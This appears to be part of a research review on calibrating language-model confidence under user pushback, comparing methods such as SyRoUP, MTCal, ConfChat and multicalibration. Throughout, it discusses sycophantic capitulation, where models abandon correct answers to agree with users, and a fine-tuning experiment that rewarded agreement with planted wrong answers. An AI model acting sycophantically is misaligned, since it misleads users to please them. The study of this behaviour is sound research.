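The auditor should first check that the region's gap is real, because a search over many regions will find some large gaps by chance. If the auditor remeasured those regions on new answers, their signed gaps would average about zero. New answers from the same logs wouldn't reveal the cause of a real gap, because the same users would still be choosing when to object. A developer can still correct the confidence in that region without knowing the cause.

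### What developers publish

Outsiders can't run most of these audits on commercial models, because the searches by Chen and colleagues and by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar need the model's internal states. Outsiders therefore depend on developers for the figures these audits produce. Hu and colleagues found no such figures in recent technical reports, but their survey predates the newest models, so it doesn't show whether the latest system cards (the safety and capability reports published with a release) include them.

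According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the card treats calibration as part of honesty and evaluates how well the model resists false premises and pressure to capitulate. A capitulation rate alone wouldn't show whether the model stays calibrated under pushback.

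## Trials of methods that calibrate by context

A developer who finds that a model's confidence is off will usually try a global rescaling first. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy) all replace each confidence with a new one that depends only on the original. Answers that start with the same confidence therefore end with the same confidence, so these methods can't raise it in one context and lower it in another. For example, the model that always reports 0.80 is right 84% of the time when nobody objects and 68% of the time after pushback. Lowering 0.80 to 0.68 corrects the confidence for disputed answers but leaves it 16 points too low for undisputed ones, and any value between 0.68 and 0.84 is wrong for both.

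In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang and colleagues found this problem with Platt scaling on science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the ECE after the first objection from 0.216 to 0.134 but raised the ECE of the first answers from 0.073 to 0.100. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered both, which can happen when the errors at both turns go in the same direction. To fix errors that go in opposite directions, a correction has to use information about an answer besides its confidence.

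### Labelling what the user did

SyRoUP, the scaling step that Sicilia and colleagues proposed alongside their experiment with user suggestions, gets this information from a label. The label gives one of four types of message: no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated confidence, one from a user who claims to be about 20% sure, or one from a user who claims to be about 80% sure. The label becomes a list u of four numbers, with a 1 for the type that applies and 0 for the rest. SyRoUP then adds two terms to the Platt equation:

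log(p / (1 − p)) = αz + β + γ₁·u + z(γ₂·u)

As before, z is the raw signal and p is the corrected confidence. The lists γ₁ and γ₂ each hold one number per type. The number in γ₁ moves that type's confidences up or down, and the number in γ₂ spreads them out or squeezes them together. This fits a separate Platt curve for each type. On the answers used for fitting, each type's average confidence then equals its accuracy, so all four signed gaps are zero.

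Sicilia and colleagues suggest that fewer than 100 marked answers are enough for ordinary Platt scaling, so fitting four curves might take a few hundred. They judged the results by how much of the variation in correctness the confidence scores explained. The table shows this measure for conversation forecasting, with confidence based on token probabilities.

| Simulated users | Platt scaling | SyRoUP |
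|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | −0.6% | 5.0% |
| Right half the time, whatever they claim | −0.1% | 0.2% |
| Always wrong | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| Right 25% of the time | −0.2% | 4.3% |
| Right 75% of the time | −0.2% | 2.3% |
| Always right | 1.4% | 6.2% |

The models tended to follow the user, so a label that predicts whether the user is right also predicts whether the answer is right. If users are right half the time whatever they claim, the label is nearly useless. With those users, SyRoUP did slightly worse than Platt scaling when the models rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. The labels also don't record whether the model's answer matches the suggestion, which would be useful when most suggestions are wrong.

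SyRoUP learns how reliable one population of users is. Suppose a developer fits it to users whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, and suppose a correct suggestion helps Llama equally whether the user says "80% sure" or states no confidence. When these users say "80% sure", about 77% of Llama's answers would be correct, and SyRoUP would report about 0.77. If the next users also say "80% sure" but are right only half the time, about 53% of the answers would be correct. SyRoUP would still report about 0.77, which is 24 points too high. Sicilia and colleagues refitted the scaling for each mix of users, so they didn't test what happens when the users change after fitting.

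### Reading the context from activations

MTCal, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed for conversations with pushback, doesn't need a label for the user's message. It learns from the language model's internal activations:

1. Collect conversations in which a user keeps objecting, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Sort the answers from each turn into bins by sequence likelihood, and calculate the accuracy in each bin.
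3. Average the model's last-layer activations over the input tokens, and train a small two-layer network to predict from them the accuracy of the answer's bin.

The language model itself doesn't change. For each of three question sets, the researchers used 800 questions to train the network, 200 to choose its best version and 1,000 to test it. The next table averages the ECE over the three models and three question sets. DCal is the same network trained to lower the pooled ECE instead of the ECE at each turn.

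| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | All turns pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.173 | 0.281 | 0.197 |
| Platt scaling | 0.161 | 0.226 | 0.174 |
| DCal | 0.085 | 0.152 | 0.098 |
| MTCal | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.048 |

The comparison between the last two rows is the best evidence so far for calibrating by context. DCal halves the pooled error of sequence likelihood but still has an ECE of 0.152 after the first objection, more than three times MTCal's. For Llama on TriviaQA, MTCal's ECE was 0.050 at the first turn and 0.023 at the second. Even a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an ECE of 0.02 or 0.03 on 1,000 answers, so the second-turn result left little room for improvement.

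MTCal may not need the activations. Its training target depends only on the turn and the sequence likelihood, so a developer could look up the accuracy of each likelihood bin at each turn in a stored table. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare MTCal with such a table, or with Platt scaling fitted separately at each turn. Either would be simpler and would work on any model whose token probabilities are available, whereas MTCal requires access to the model's internals.

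Apricot, an older method, trains a separate small language model to estimate confidence from only the original question and the current answer, not the objection. On TriviaQA, its ECE at turn 2 was 0.052 for Llama and 0.117 for Qwen, compared with 0.023 and 0.031 for MTCal. For Gemma the two methods were about equal. Apricot's score doesn't depend on the wording of an objection, which should make it robust to unfamiliar pushback, but it also can't account for real evidence in an objection.

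Zhang and colleagues also used MTCal to choose the model's words, in a decoding method called ConfChat. At each step, ConfChat takes the five most probable next tokens, asks MTCal for its confidence in each, and scores the token as

score = 0.4 × probability + 0.6 × confidence

At the first turn, ConfChat picks the token with the highest score. At later turns, it adds the first-turn scores to the current ones before picking. It raised first-turn accuracy by 1.3 points on average and kept accuracy fairly stable as the user continued to object. It did better than both a prompt warning the model about misleading users and a method that wrote the model's confidence into the conversation.

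Much of this stability may come from the scoring rule, which favours earlier candidates. A token that was a candidate at both turns can score up to 2, while one that appears only after the objection can score at most 1. This helps in the experiment because only one of the eight objections names another answer, and on the science questions that answer is always wrong. When a user rightly corrects Sydney to Canberra, the model should change its answer, but the experiment doesn't show how often ConfChat would do so.

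### Groups of prompts and reasoning

The multicalibration algorithm described earlier needs a list of groups. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues built the list in two ways. They clustered prompts with similar meanings, and they asked a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. They then corrected P(True) for four small open models on six question sets.

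The original algorithm overfitted, because it estimated accuracies from very small sets of answers. On all six question sets its Brier score was worse than that of an ordinary scaling method similar to Platt's. Detommaso and colleagues made three changes:

- The algorithm corrects all answers in a group above or below some confidence, which makes the sets larger.
- It fits a small scaling curve to each set instead of adding a constant.
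- It stops when the error on separate data stops falling, or when the next set is too small.

The improved version was better than the original everywhere, but its average Brier score beat that of ordinary scaling by at most 0.004. On MMLU, for example, the average score was 0.305 before any correction, 0.228 after ordinary scaling, 0.252 with the original algorithm and 0.225 with the improved one. The improved version helped slightly more with calibration within subjects. It had a lower error than ordinary scaling in all 16 MMLU subject areas, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by from almost nothing (psychology) to 4 points (security).

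Good calibration within a topic can also hide errors. In October 2026, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* reported an example from Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions. After calibration by topic, answers with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 had an average confidence of 76.1%, close to their accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50% were correct when the model's written reasoning had treated at least two answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. The figures imply that the group with 50% accuracy had 34 answers, so both percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference.

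The researchers therefore had another language model read the reasoning and answer ten questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or retracted an earlier claim. Each question defined a group. They calibrated P(True) on topics, on reasoning or on both, with these Brier scores:

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
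| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning to topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15%, but calibration within topics hardly changed. The gain probably comes mostly from better discrimination, since the reasoning helps tell right answers from wrong ones on the same topic. Topics mattered most on PopQA, where confidence in the worst topic was typically off by 66 points with all answers treated as one group, and by 30 points with calibration by topic.

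Neither study included pushback. A developer could in principle add "the user disputed the answer" to the list of groups, and Detommaso and colleagues mention that groups can use information about the user. Reasoning groups might pick up some effects of pushback without such a label if objections make the model's written reasoning more hesitant. But they don't help if the model gives in without visible reasoning, as Claude Haiku 4.5 often did on arithmetic problems.

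### Correcting by region

A developer who doesn't know which groups matter can use the miscalibration field, which estimates accuracy minus confidence for each question from similar questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar turn this estimate, δ, into a correction:

new confidence = c × (1 − tanh(α|δ|)) if δ is negative

new confidence = c + (1 − c) × tanh(α|δ|) if δ is zero or positive

Here c is the old confidence. Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the result always stays between 0 and 1. The researchers choose a single constant α using separate data.

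In their tests on 12 base models and four benchmarks, this local correction lowered the average calibration error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions, without worsening calibration in the well-calibrated ones. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved overall calibration but often worsened it in regions where it had been good. The local correction's advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region grew with the variation in the field, as expected if opposite errors were the problem. However, the field defined both the corrections and the regions used to judge them, so a comparison on independently chosen groups might have been less favourable.

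In the running example, the formula also can't correct both contexts with a single α. The true values of δ are −0.12 after pushback and +0.04 otherwise. With α at about 1.26, the formula lowers disputed answers from 0.80 to the correct 0.68, but raises the others only to 0.81 instead of 0.84. An α of about 5 would correct the others but lower the disputed answers to 0.37. This happens because the formula moves each confidence by a fraction of the available room, and near the top of the scale there is much more room to lower a confidence than to raise it. Adding δ to the confidence would correct both contexts.

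### Contexts the methods haven't seen

All of these methods learn from marked answers and assume that future answers will resemble them. The table shows how far each study tested that assumption.

| Method | New in the tests | Same as in the fitting data |
|---|---|---|
| SyRoUP | Questions | Types of suggestion, accuracy of the users |
| MTCal | Questions, including two other question sets | The eight objections, a user who disputes everything |
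| Groups of prompts | Questions | Question sets |
| Groups of reasoning | Questions, including other benchmarks | Questions asked without pushback |
| Local correction | Questions | Benchmarks, questions asked without pushback |

None of the five studies tested a correction on unfamiliar pushback, on real users or on a different language model. The closest test for conversations was of MTCal, which Zhang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on the other two question sets. It performed almost as well there and still clearly beat Platt scaling. This is good evidence that MTCal doesn't depend on the subject of the questions, but the simulated user chose from the same eight messages throughout.

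The reasoning study examined larger changes in the data by calibrating on one benchmark and testing on another, in all 12 possible directions. Calibration on topics and reasoning together beat the uncorrected scores in 11 of them. The exception was calibrating on PopQA, where Qwen3-8B gets 21% of the questions right, and testing on MMLU, where it gets 83%. The correction fitted to PopQA lowered the model's confidence too much for MMLU, which raised the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.269. Calibration on topics alone raised it to 0.432. Reasoning groups performed better than topics in every direction, perhaps because a sign of hesitation means much the same thing in any subject.

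Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees cover only prompts distributed like those in the calibration data, and exclude adversarial ones.

Zhang and colleagues could run a better test on their conversations with little extra work, by training MTCal on seven of the eight objections and testing it on the one left out. Leaving out "I would say the answer should be A" would be the most informative, because Huang and Zhang's results suggest that success with objections that don't name an answer might not carry over to one that does.

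### Whether the extra step is worth it

Some researchers doubt that multicalibration after training achieves much. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found that models which are already calibrated overall tend to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. They ran 40,000 experiments on eight datasets and ten models, with groups such as college graduates over 40. Multicalibration after training needs labeled examples that could otherwise have helped to train the model, so they also trained the models without it on those examples.

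Theory supports the objection. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the fact that correcting a miscalibrated group lowers a predictor's squared error. A slightly larger network could make that correction itself, so if extra size no longer reduces the error much, no large errors can remain in groups that a small network can recognize. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) partly blames the algorithms, which lose information by rounding predictions to a limited set of values at every step.

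The objection is strong for a classifier trained directly on the outcome its confidence is supposed to predict. It is weaker for a chatbot, because nobody has trained its sequence likelihood to predict whether an answer is correct once a user has pushed back. The objection's premise also fails for the models in the pushback experiment, which weren't well calibrated before the pushback. The largest language model in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* had 90 million parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers had fine-tuned it for the task.

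Detommaso and colleagues' results partly support the objection, since ordinary scaling achieved nearly all the improvement in Brier score. But a small change in that score can hide a large error in one context, as in the running example. The choice of groups probably matters more than the choice of algorithm. Dividing questions by topic improved little on ordinary scaling for most MMLU subjects, while dividing answers by turn cut the error after pushback by about 70% compared with the same network trained on the pooled target. A developer with few marked answers should therefore start with one or two contexts in which accuracy clearly changes, and use a simple correction for each.

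### Changing the model itself

Corrections after the fact don't change the model's behaviour, but further training can change both its answers and its confidence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tried to show how training can harm calibration. It trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for anything else, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103 on 1,000 MMLU questions, but as noted earlier, this rise could easily be due to chance.

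But this doesn't show that sycophantic training is harmless. At the start, Qwen tended to correct the user, doing so in two of three sampled conversations. The evidence that its behaviour shifted is a growing training loss, which is indirect. The reward was also crude, because a reply that quoted the wrong answer to refute it counted as agreement unless it contained a listed word or phrase such as "wrong" or "actually". Most importantly, the MMLU questions included no pressure from a user. A model could learn to defer confidently to users and still be as well calibrated as before when nobody suggests an answer.

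The paper also tested a global rescaling with 20 adjustable numbers, fitted to 200 of the questions. On the other 800, it lowered the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042. The paper stresses that this is still higher than the 0.037 of a model fine-tuned on correct answers, but it is lower than the 0.060 of the original model after the same rescaling. With 800 questions, none of these differences is good evidence of lasting damage.

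For future training, the paper proposes (but doesn't test) a penalty equal to the distance between the model's confidence and the outcome, |p − outcome|. This penalty would make calibration worse. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1. The model would learn to report complete certainty in every answer that is more likely right than wrong. Squaring the distance solves the problem, because the average penalty is then 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

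The paper also proposes a limit on how much training may raise ECE. If the limit applied to pooled ECE, errors in different contexts could cancel out, so the developer would need a separate limit for each context, including conversations with pushback.

A squared penalty doesn't require a list of contexts, because the model can use the conversation as input and minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its chance of being right in that conversation. But the model would still learn from its training data how reliable users are. If those users disputed every answer, the model would be overconfident when the selective users described earlier objected, because their objections carry information.
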